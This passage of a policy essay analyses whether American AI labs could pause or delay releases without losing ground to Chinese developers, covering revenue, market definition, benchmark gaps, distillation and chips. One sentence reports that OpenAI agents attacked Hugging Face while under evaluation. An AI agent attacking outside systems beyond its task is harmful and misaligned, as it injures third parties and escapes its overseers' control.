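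Chinese developers had a clearer effect on OpenAI's open-weight models. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Altman later told CNBC that without such a release the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models, and that this was a major factor in the decision. The gpt-oss models were a second product line, well behind OpenAI's best model. The larger one scored 141 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later without publishing its weights, scored 150.

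Chinese competition may also have affected the price cuts of September 2026. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), and OpenAI designed it for high-volume work, where a cheap Chinese model could be an alternative. But OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic's cheaper model, launched the same day, and outsiders can't tell how much each rival influenced the price without seeing OpenAI's pricing documents.

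An agreement that covered only frontier models would leave American developers free to respond to this kind of competition. OpenAI could have published gpt-oss and cut the price of Luna while holding back a more capable model.

### China as a reason for speed

Executives often mention China when they want something from the government. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". In the same submission it asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted work, both of which would have helped OpenAI even without competition from DeepSeek.

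Amodei made a similar argument in July 2026, shortly before the employees' letter came out. In a statement on open-weight models that Willison quotes, he warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than the United States and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's sales as well as the American lead.

In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, which one of its executives expected to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That suggests Amodei's fear of Chinese AI is sincere, but it is much weaker evidence about whether he would have released any particular model later if DeepSeek had been further behind.

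We can't tell how much China adds to the pressure by looking at the companies' behaviour either, because OpenAI and Anthropic are such close rivals that each would have reason to hurry even without Chinese competition. Only an agreement that held back all the leading American developers would let us separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of domestic competition. If the companies that signed it still wanted to shorten their tests, fear of China would be a likely explanation, but so would their computing bills.

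## Where Chinese and American AI products compete for the same customers

When all the leading American developers delay a new model, their customers can wait for it, keep using an older one or switch to a Chinese model. Not every customer can switch, because law and company policy prevent many Chinese and American products from competing for the same customers.

### The barriers on each side

OpenAI has blocked access to its programming interface from China since July 2024. Google and Anthropic don't offer their models there either, and Anthropic also bans majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. Some customers get around these bans. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies.

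Chinese law would keep American chatbots from the general public in China even if their developers lifted their own bans on use there. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The assessment covers political content, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have not gone through it. The rules exempt AI that a company uses only internally, so the developers' bans are the main barrier to selling to companies for that use.

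Chinese developers face fewer obstacles in the United States. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and Australia and Taiwan imposed similar bans on their national governments. But a private American company can generally use a Chinese model. If it doesn't want to send data to China, it can download an open-weight model or pay an American host to run one.

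A release hold would cost American developers almost no revenue in China, where they sell very little, but it could lead customers in other countries to switch to Chinese models.

### The gap in revenue

Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated that seven Chinese developers had $10.7 billion in annual recurring revenue between March and August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than $100 billion. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, led the Chinese companies with about $4 billion, and Alibaba had $2.4 billion. DeepSeek had $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

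Annual recurring revenue usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, which exaggerates what a fast-growing company has earned. MiniMax's reached $800 million in August, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026), but The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* puts its sales for the first half of the year at $116.6 million. DeepSeek took in $70.7 million in seven months, Fortune (2026) reports. These companies may soon be much larger, though, as Z.ai's annual recurring revenue rose about twentyfold between January and August.

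Much of this revenue comes from customers in China whom American developers do not serve. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* explains that Chinese companies there earn money mainly through cloud platforms, project contracts and charges for computing, whereas foreign developers rely on subscriptions and direct payments for model access. If American developers held back releases, that business would hardly be affected.

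### Consumer assistants

ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's has 170 million and DeepSeek's has 130 million. These figures come from *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, 张's article on a Chinese financial news site about an Epoch AI report. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users each week as Doubao has in a month, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Most of the Chinese companies' users live in China, so Chinese and American companies are not competing for them.

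User counts are also a poor guide to revenue, because only about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025. MiniMax is one of the few Chinese developers that depend on foreign customers. They provided about 70 per cent of its 2025 revenue, according to *Chinese AI models harness token economy, expand global footprint*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's consumer apps had 27.6 million monthly users but only 1.77 million paying ones. The apps' gross margin was 4.7 per cent.

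The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025) reports a ranking of private companies' AI apps, listing the 100 with the most recurring revenue. Four Chinese companies were on the list in August 2025, with 1.23 per cent of its total recurring revenue. The ranking is old and leaves out listed companies such as Alibaba. It also covers more than chatbots, since one of the four, Plaud, sells voice recorders.

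If ChatGPT subscribers heard that the next model would be late, few would cancel, because they would still have the current one. Some might try DeepSeek's free app, but DeepSeek would pay to serve them and earn no revenue from them.

### What traffic on OpenRouter measures

Businesses mostly buy AI through a programming interface, or API, which lets their software send requests to a model, and they pay by the token. The best-known evidence that they are turning to Chinese models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models and switch easily between them. Chinese models handled 4.5 per cent of American companies' tokens there in the first half of 2025. From February 8, 2026, they handled more than 30 per cent every week, peaking at 46 per cent, according to CNBC figures relayed by 许 in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*. 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*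 puts the July share higher, at about 58 per cent, though the two accounts may count traffic differently.

Price is the main attraction of Chinese models. An OpenRouter employee says in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* that Chinese open-weight models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than leading American ones. The gap can be wider per task. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) reports that Chinese models cost $0.04 to $0.50 per task, compared with $1 to $2 for high-end GPT models and about $2 to $4 for Claude models.

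But OpenRouter's customers are not typical. According to JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, many businesses buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a cloud provider, and a service built for switching between models attracts people who want to switch. OpenRouter is also small. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimated its annualised revenue at $140 million in July. OpenRouter keeps a fee of about 5 per cent, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, so its customers were spending roughly $2.8 billion a year through it, less than 3 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning.

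Token counts also overstate the Chinese share of spending. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that premium companies' tokens cost 10 to 30 times more. If Chinese models have 60 per cent of the tokens and American models have the rest at ten times the price, Chinese models have 13 per cent of the spending. At thirty times the price, they have about 5 per cent.

Some American companies have moved a great deal of work to Chinese models. Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June and expects to save millions of dollars. AI Central's *The Undercut* reports that the crypto exchange Coinbase runs 1,200 agents on Chinese models and has halved its spending on AI. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* reports that Amazon, Walmart and other large companies have capped their staff's use of AI or pushed them toward cheaper models, though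 these models aren't necessarily Chinese. All these companies acted to save money, not because they were waiting for a delayed model, and they would probably have done the same without a safety agreement.

Export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 18 days from June 12, the closest thing yet to a trial of a release hold. AI Central claims that American companies' use of Chinese models surged during that period. But their use had already been rising for months, and Z.ai released a strong, cheap model, GLM-5.2, in June. According to 华尔街见闻's figures, the Chinese share was highest in the first week of July, after Fable 5 had returned. The episode is weak evidence either way, because customers could also have switched to OpenAI or Google, whose models would be less attractive under a joint hold.

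### Coding tools

Programming accounts for more than half of OpenRouter's traffic, according to AI Central, and it is where Chinese developers are best placed to take paying customers from American ones. GLM-5.2 scored within a percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a test of AI agents at about a fifth of the cost. Its daily traffic on the developer platform Vercel grew 27-fold during its first full week, which is less impressive than it sounds because a new model starts with almost no traffic.

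Z.ai earned 86.5 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from selling access to its models, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). The company says its customers used the models more after it raised API prices by 83 per cent early in the year. If so, at least some of them were buying for quality as well as price.

The software around a model can discourage switching. UK Investor Magazine's *Chinese AI* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, performs better than a standard set-up of a rival tool, OpenClaw, even when both use the same Claude model. A team that has built its work around Claude Code would lose that software as well as the model if it left. But a toolmaker can also change models for its customers. Cursor, an American coding tool, adopted Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 as an underlying model, so programmers may use a Chinese model without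 choosing to.

### Models that customers run themselves

Chinese models accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American models for 15.8 per cent, according to figures that BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* credits to Stanford's institute for AI. By autumn 2026, roughly 70 per cent of the modified models on the site were based on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

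Download counts do not measure sales or use. A student may download a model and never run it, an automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times, and a company may download a model once and use it to serve a million customers. Counts of modified models favour small models that hobbyists can afford to adapt. Both figures are good evidence of what developers experiment with, but large businesses may choose differently. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier ones. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells closed models, but the gap in revenue supports the claim.

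Most of the money customers pay for a Chinese open-weight model can go to companies other than its developer. Epoch AI estimated that about 8 per cent of spending on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek. Z.ai put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter on August 26 and published its weights at the same time. Within a day 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by September 15 there were 26, eight of them charging less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88 to 22 per cent in 20 days, although total use grew. One host sold DeepSeek's V4 Pro for 87 per cent less than the official price, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar*.

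Moonshot AI is trying to collect more money from companies that offer its Kimi K3 model. The licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to negotiate a commercial agreement. Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of what they earn from the model. Moonshot may struggle to enforce the licence, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

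### Governments and third countries

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to buy the other country's AI for official work, whatever American developers agree among themselves. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Z.ai earned 73.7 per cent of its 2025 revenue from private installations for customers such as government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, though that share fell to 13.5 per cent in the first half of 2026.

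Governments and businesses in other countries can more often choose between Chinese and American products. Several European companies, including Siemens, have been experimenting with Chinese open-weight models, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. UK Investor Magazine expects companies in the Middle East and Southeast Asia to face fewer compliance problems with such models than American and European companies do. According to Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), if Western companies retreated to premium customers and government contracts, they could cede much of the world market to cheaper Chinese products, as has already happened with mobile phones. Unlike such a retreat, a release hold leaves older American models on sale, but a long one could have a similar effect on customers who want the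 best model they can afford.

### How an antitrust economist would define the market

Economists define a market by asking what customers would do if their present choices got worse. They start with a narrow group of products and imagine that one company controls them all. If this hypothetical monopolist could profitably raise the price by a small but significant amount, usually 5 per cent, the group is a market. If too many customers would leave, they add the products those customers would choose and repeat the test.

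How many departures are too many depends on the profit margin. Rhodium put Anthropic's gross margin at about 65 per cent. On each $100 of sales, a company with that margin keeps $65 after the cost of serving the customer, and a 5 per cent price rise increases this to $70. It can therefore lose up to 5/70 of its sales, or about 7 per cent, before the price rise stops paying. In general, for a price rise *p* and a margin *m*, the largest loss it can afford is:

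critical loss = *p* / (*p* + *m*)

The American agencies' merger guidelines also allow the test to use a fall in quality instead of a price rise, which suits a delayed model better. If a customer thinks a new model is worth 30 per cent more than the old one, an eight-week delay loses them 30 × 8/52, or about 4.6 per cent of the old model's value over a year. That is close to the usual 5 per cent price rise, so the test gives a reasonable idea of how customers would react to a short delay. With a six-month delay, the customer would lose 15 per cent.

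Sellers often negotiate separate prices with different customers. Economists can then define separate markets for those customers, even if they all use the same model.

An American bank might use Claude to review contracts and check code. If only Anthropic raised its price, the bank could switch to OpenAI or Google, so Claude alone is not a market. If all the closed American models cost 5 per cent more, the bank would probably pay. It could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, which would keep its customers' data out of China, but it would have to satisfy its security staff and regulators and would find it harder to hold the developer responsible for failures.

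By Rhodium's figures, the bank already pays at least four times as much per task for Claude as it would for a Chinese model. A customer that has turned down a saving of 75 per cent is unlikely to leave over another 5 per cent. For this customer, closed American models compete only with each other. That may change, because the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is already among the five most-used models on LaunchLemonade, a platform for AI agents in regulated industries, although Claude and ChatGPT lead.

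A start-up in Jakarta, Indonesia, that answers customers' messages for small shops might need 10,000 tasks a month. At the prices above, it would pay $400 to $5,000 a month for a Chinese model, $10,000 to $20,000 for a high-end GPT model and $20,000 to $40,000 for Claude. No law or company policy stops it from using the Chinese model. If prices rose for the expensive American models, their developers would lose whatever business they had from customers like this, so any definition of the market must include Chinese models and the independent hosts that run them.

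A price comparison between Chinese and American models should include the cheap American ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna has a lower input price than the $0.14 per million tokens that DeepSeek charged for V4 Flash in July, though Luna isn't necessarily cheaper to use, because the bill also depends on the price of output tokens and the number of tokens each task needs. A delay to the next frontier model doesn't, for now, affect a start-up that only buys cheaper models. The customers most willing to choose a Chinese model are often those least affected by a hold on frontier releases.

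### Estimating diversion

An agreement among all the leading American developers delays a company's most popular competing products along with its own, so economists can't assume, as they often do without better evidence, that its lost customers would go to competitors in proportion to market share. No one has surveyed customers about what they would do in that case. The figures in the table are therefore rough judgments for a hold of a few months, and someone with the same evidence could reasonably arrive at figures twice or half as high.

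The middle column is the share of lost usage that would move to Chinese models. The right-hand column is an upper limit on the diversion ratio in dollars, assuming that Chinese models cost at most 40 per cent as much as American ones (60 per cent for consumer subscriptions) and that Chinese developers receive all the money spent on their models.

| Customers | Lost usage moving to Chinese models | Lost revenue going to Chinese developers |
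|---|---|---|
| Large companies in regulated industries | 0–5% | At most 2% |
| Users of paid coding tools | 10–35% | At most 14% |
| Developers who choose by price | 30–60% | At most 24% |
| Subscribers to consumer assistants | 2–10% | At most 6% |
| American and allied governments | About 0 | About 0 |
| Other governments | 10–40% | At most 16% |

The estimates are most certain for American and allied governments and least certain for other governments. The table omits customers who already run their own models because they seldom pay the signatories. In every row, Chinese developers would probably receive well under the limit, since independent hosts take much of the revenue from open-weight models.

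For the signatories as a whole, the result depends on which customers they lose. If regulated companies account for half of lost sales, coding tools for 30 per cent, and price-sensitive developers and consumers for 10 per cent each, the upper limits imply that Chinese developers collect about 8 per cent, or roughly $330 million of $4 billion in lost sales. Chinese models could pick up a larger share of the lost usage, as much as a fifth.

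### Would the lost revenue go to China?

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published a study of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It accepts that American developers would lose revenue but argues that this revenue "wouldn't necessarily flow to the Chinese labs". The evidence on customers supports this. Many would keep paying for an older American model, and those who switched to a Chinese model would pay less, often to an American company hosting it.

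An extra $330 million in sales would also make little difference to how fast Chinese developers could advance. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from investors in the first eight months of 2026, according to 凤凰网. The extra sales would be little more than 1 per cent of that, before the cost of serving the customers. They may also help indirectly, since investors value Moonshot at about 50 times its annual revenue and might pay even more for a company that was winning customers from OpenAI.

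People who expect cheap models to win world markets are less concerned with which companies earn the revenue. AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* calls the Chinese models' success on OpenRouter "a price story, not a capability story", and expects demand to move to low-cost open models if the American developers' revenue slows. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also attributes the popularity of Chinese models to their low cost, and to demand for capable open models to power AI agents. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claimed in 2026 to have trained a large model entirely on Chinese chips, and Fortune (2026) reports that the model performed as well as those OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February.

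Many customers will probably choose a model that is good enough and cheap. These customers are already leaving, even though American developers release new models every few weeks, and faster progress would not bring them back unless it also made American models cheaper. A long slowdown could matter more, because Chinese models would become good enough for more kinds of work while American models did not improve. A start-up that had built its products on Chinese models might not switch back when the slowdown ended.

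*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how China can gain from AI models that earn no revenue. Cheap open models help Chinese companies put AI into factories, logistics and robots, which produce real-world data and strengthen China's lead in manufacturing. An American release hold would do little to speed this up, since most of those factories are in China and could not readily buy American models even without a hold. Factories in Vietnam or Mexico could buy them, and a hold might lead some to install Chinese models instead.

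## How far Chinese developers trail, and what happens when the leaders slow down

How much capability Chinese developers would gain from an American slowdown depends on how far behind they are when it starts and how much of their speed comes from following the leaders.

### Measuring the gap

Evaluators usually express the gap in months, counting back from the release of the best Chinese model to the first American model that was at least as good. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. The first American model to score at least that high was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on November 18, 2025, so Moonshot was five months behind.

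Two government institutes make similar comparisons with their own tests. CAISI (2026), the American one, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking, as does the newest comparison in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Some of these measures compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the result is much the same, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed.

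| Source and period | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
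| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Chinese and American models overall | 6–7 months, or about 9 with unreleased models |

The average since 2023 is higher than this year's figure partly because Chinese developers started so far behind. None passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release. The four-month figure also comes from a lenient test, which treats an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months.

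Developers can also prepare for well-known tests. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro performing about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, whose evaluation included unpublished tests, found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91 on a public set of science questions, but they scored 44 and 60 on an unpublished programming test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate.

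The gap also varies by skill. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old American models on short hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months old. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

All these measures date a model from its release. Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead. That is one writer's estimate, and outsiders have no good way to check it.

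A Chinese developer that has matched a seven-month-old American model may need more than seven months to match today's best one if American progress has sped up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap (the age of the matched model) from the forward-looking gap (the time needed to match today's best), and doubts that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had caught up in July, although benchmark results seemed to show it had. In a joint British and American test that month, K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

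The gap may have widened since then. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which explains some of the difference, but the article forecasts that the gap will reach about nine months. Seven months is still a reasonable starting figure, though it may be a little low.

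### What followers learn from the leaders

Fast following means advancing by learning from a leader's models, methods and publications, which costs less than making the same discoveries independently. ChinaTalk compares it to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. Chinese developers have good reason to do it because they have far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

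Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most disputed method. By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation, compared with the 16 million it reported in February. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba accounted for 151 million of the nearly 200 million, and that its campaign focused on software engineering and long tasks.

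Distillation helps much more with some skills than with others. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that a lab with no system for training a skill can improve enormously at it by collecting answers from a leader's model, but that most distillation is a fairly harmless way of cleaning up existing data. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American companies are describing a widely accepted technique as theft. The technique is ordinary, but the companies object to competitors using it on their models without permission.

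Both Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass collection of their outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data that distillers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent. At OpenAI, testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But ChinaTalk points out that a customer using a model to write software still has to see the code and most of the model's actions. A Chinese developer can run the code, keep what works and train on it, so it can keep learning from American models in software, the field where it is already closest to them.

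Followers also save money by waiting. They can adopt efficiency methods that others have proved, without paying for the failed experiments. They can buy datasets and training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises) for much less some months after the leaders did. They read American papers, hear gossip and may receive stolen secrets. They also use American chips. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that overseas data centres provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth.

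If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers could still use the methods already published and the chips already smuggled, but they would have fewer new models to distil and fewer new methods to copy.

### How much distillation has contributed

The Institute for Progress has also tried to estimate how far distillation narrows the gap, as ChinaTalk describes. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead by 6.5 months, to 6.5 months, which is close to what Epoch AI measures.

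The match leaves no room for other forms of fast following or for China's own discoveries. If those matter too, either the computing advantage is worth more than 13 months or distillation is worth less than 6.5. ChinaTalk favors the first explanation and thinks that all fast following together is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, and that without it Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind.

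The institute based its figure partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1. These experiments are an imperfect guide because DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, while a company distilling Claude today cannot see all of Claude's. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, says that working out what share of China's progress comes from distillation would be complex. The 6.5-month estimate is best read as evidence that the share is large.

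### The arithmetic of a slowdown

Suppose the American lead is *G* months. For *T* months the leaders run at a share *s* of their normal pace and the followers run at a share *f* of theirs. The new lead, in months of normal progress, is:

new lead = *G* + (*s* − *f*)*T*

If American developers have a seven-month lead and slow to three-quarters of their normal pace, they make nine months of progress in a year instead of twelve. The table shows how the lead changes depending on how much the Chinese developers slow down.

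| Followers' pace (*f*) | Lead after 12 months | Lead after 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 4 | −5 (China ahead) |
| 0.85 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 (same as the leaders) | 7 | 7 |

If the followers don't slow down at all, the lead lasts 28 months. A complete halt would use it up in seven.

The last column matters because Amodei hopes to delay critical levels of capability by a year or two, and at three-quarters pace it takes four years to fall one year behind schedule. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that he also accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. With a seven-month lead, American developers can delay for a year and stay ahead only if Chinese developers lose more than five months as well. If the true lead is nine months, Chinese developers must lose more than three. A two-year delay would require them to lose at least 15 months.

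The followers would probably not keep the same pace for so long, because as they get closer to the leaders they have less to copy and must rely more on their own research. They would therefore advance faster early in a slowdown than later. Copying alone cannot put a country in first place, but a country that also does original research might eventually get there.

### Limiting inputs or holding back releases

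ChinaTalk considers two ways American AI developers might slow down. In one, they accept limits on computing power or on using AI to automate AI research. In the other, they keep building at the usual speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk expects the first to use up a chunk of the American lead but not all of it, and the second to preserve or even widen the lead. It concludes that the United States could slow down on its own more safely than most people think.

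The first result depends on how weakly progress responds to computing power. Each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving up a large share of it shortens the lead less than one might expect. By the Institute for Progress's figures, a sixteenfold advantage, or four doublings, gives a lead of 13 months, or about three and a quarter months per doubling. American developers would therefore lose about three and a quarter months of their lead if they stopped using half their computing power, and about six weeks if they stopped using a quarter. These estimates assume that the past relationship between computing power and progress holds and that Chinese developers gain no computing power in the meantime.

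Limits on automated research might slow American developers much more, since Amodei considers such research the main cause of the recent acceleration. If American developers stopped using AI to build new models and Chinese developers kept doing so with slightly older ones, the American pace could fall well below three-quarters while the Chinese pace hardly changed.

A release hold works differently because developers can still use their new models during the hold. Suppose an American company finishes a model in month 0 and would normally release it in month 2, and a Chinese company would match it in month 9. A six-month hold moves the release to month 8. If the Chinese company was depending on the released model, it catches up six months later, in month 15, and the gap between when the two companies finish their models grows from nine months to 15. If it was learning nothing from American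 releases, it still catches up in month 9 and the gap stays the same.

Customers and network defenders see only released models, so for them the lead could fall from seven months to one. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. A hold that kept a model from everyone could use up most of this time, but releasing the model early to trusted defenders would preserve that time.

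A release hold also does not address dangers inside the developers' own systems. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were undergoing an evaluation, and a longer wait before release would not have stopped them. So the option that best protects the American lead leaves much of what worries Amodei unaddressed.

### Whether followers would slow down too

The best evidence comes from the autumn of 2026, when American companies made distillation harder. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and one source attributed this partly to the new safeguards. Another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. This supports the claim that Chinese developers slow down when they can learn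 less from American models.

But the sources are anonymous, and other things changed at the same time. On November 19 a Commerce Department rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a way to separate the effects of the chip rule from those of blocking distillation. Blocking distillation delays updates to existing models, because it mostly affects post-training, the later stage that teaches a model particular skills, while limits on computing power affect the huge initial training runs behind a new flagship.

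As safeguards made Anthropic's and OpenAI's models harder to distil, Moonshot turned to those of Google and Meta, according to The Business Times. So if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back new models while Google and Meta kept releasing theirs, Chinese developers would lose much less than if all four held back.

Preventing distillation would also weaken the case that China slows down when America does. If Chinese developers could no longer learn much from American models, they would fall further behind, perhaps toward the 13-month gap predicted from computing power alone. But the progress they still made would be mostly their own, so an American slowdown would hardly affect it. In the equation, *G* rises and *f* moves closer to 1.

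#### Independent research

Chinese laboratories do a good deal of original work. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says distillation can improve a model only so much and does not fully explain their progress. American researchers recognise the innovations in their published papers. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to changes in its architecture and denies that distillation was responsible. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, complains that people accuse a whole country when Anthropic had named three companies. Anthropic has since named several more.

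ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. One reported reason was to avoid trouble with Washington. Another was that copying Claude could at best narrow the gap and would make overtaking it hard. If ByteDance keeps to the ban and doesn't fall behind its Chinese competitors, distillation probably matters less than the Institute for Progress thinks.

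Chinese companies also follow American ones in deciding what to build. AI Under Heaven describes a pattern of American companies launching models with new abilities and Chinese equivalents following four to six months later. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer proven ideas to pursue, but more of them might develop their own.

#### Chips

China's shortage of chips limits how fast its developers can go, whatever the Americans do. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total computing power of Huawei's chips at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of the advanced memory produced by the Chinese company CXMT is usable.

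Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while smaller developers such as Moonshot have to rent them. Middlemen may find data centres in countries such as Kazakhstan, and American chips already stockpiled in Hong Kong could enter mainland China. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. An agreement to slow down for several years carries a risk that a short one does not, because Chinese chip production may improve before the longer one ends.

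#### Theft and models kept inside

If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, they would get all of its capability at once, and the American lead in models would vanish that day, however fast either side was moving. Chinese developers would still have less computing power for building the next one. Release holds make theft more attractive, because rivals cannot distil a model without querying it. Holds might also give developers time to improve their security, but only if they used the time that way.

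Models that companies use only internally make it harder to judge how quickly Chinese developers are catching up. If American developers held back releases for a long time, public benchmarks would show Chinese models closing the gap even if the best unreleased American models were pulling away. Officials in Washington might then end an agreement that was working. More Chinese developers could also keep their best models private, as Anthropic says some already do, and Americans would no longer know how much of their lead was left.

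Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat if American ones did, but they have too many other sources of progress to slow down by the same amount. For a slowdown of about a year, a pace of 0.85 seems a more reasonable guess than either 0.75 or 1. Nobody has measured this, and Moonshot may slow down by quite a different amount than ByteDance.

### What a lead is worth

Bauschard, a writer on education and a critic of the race narrative, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei has mostly asserted, rather than shown, that a Chinese lead would allow China to dominate democracies militarily. He asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. AI-driven drones also need minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines, which a better benchmark score does not provide. In his view, a lead in capability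 matters only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter.

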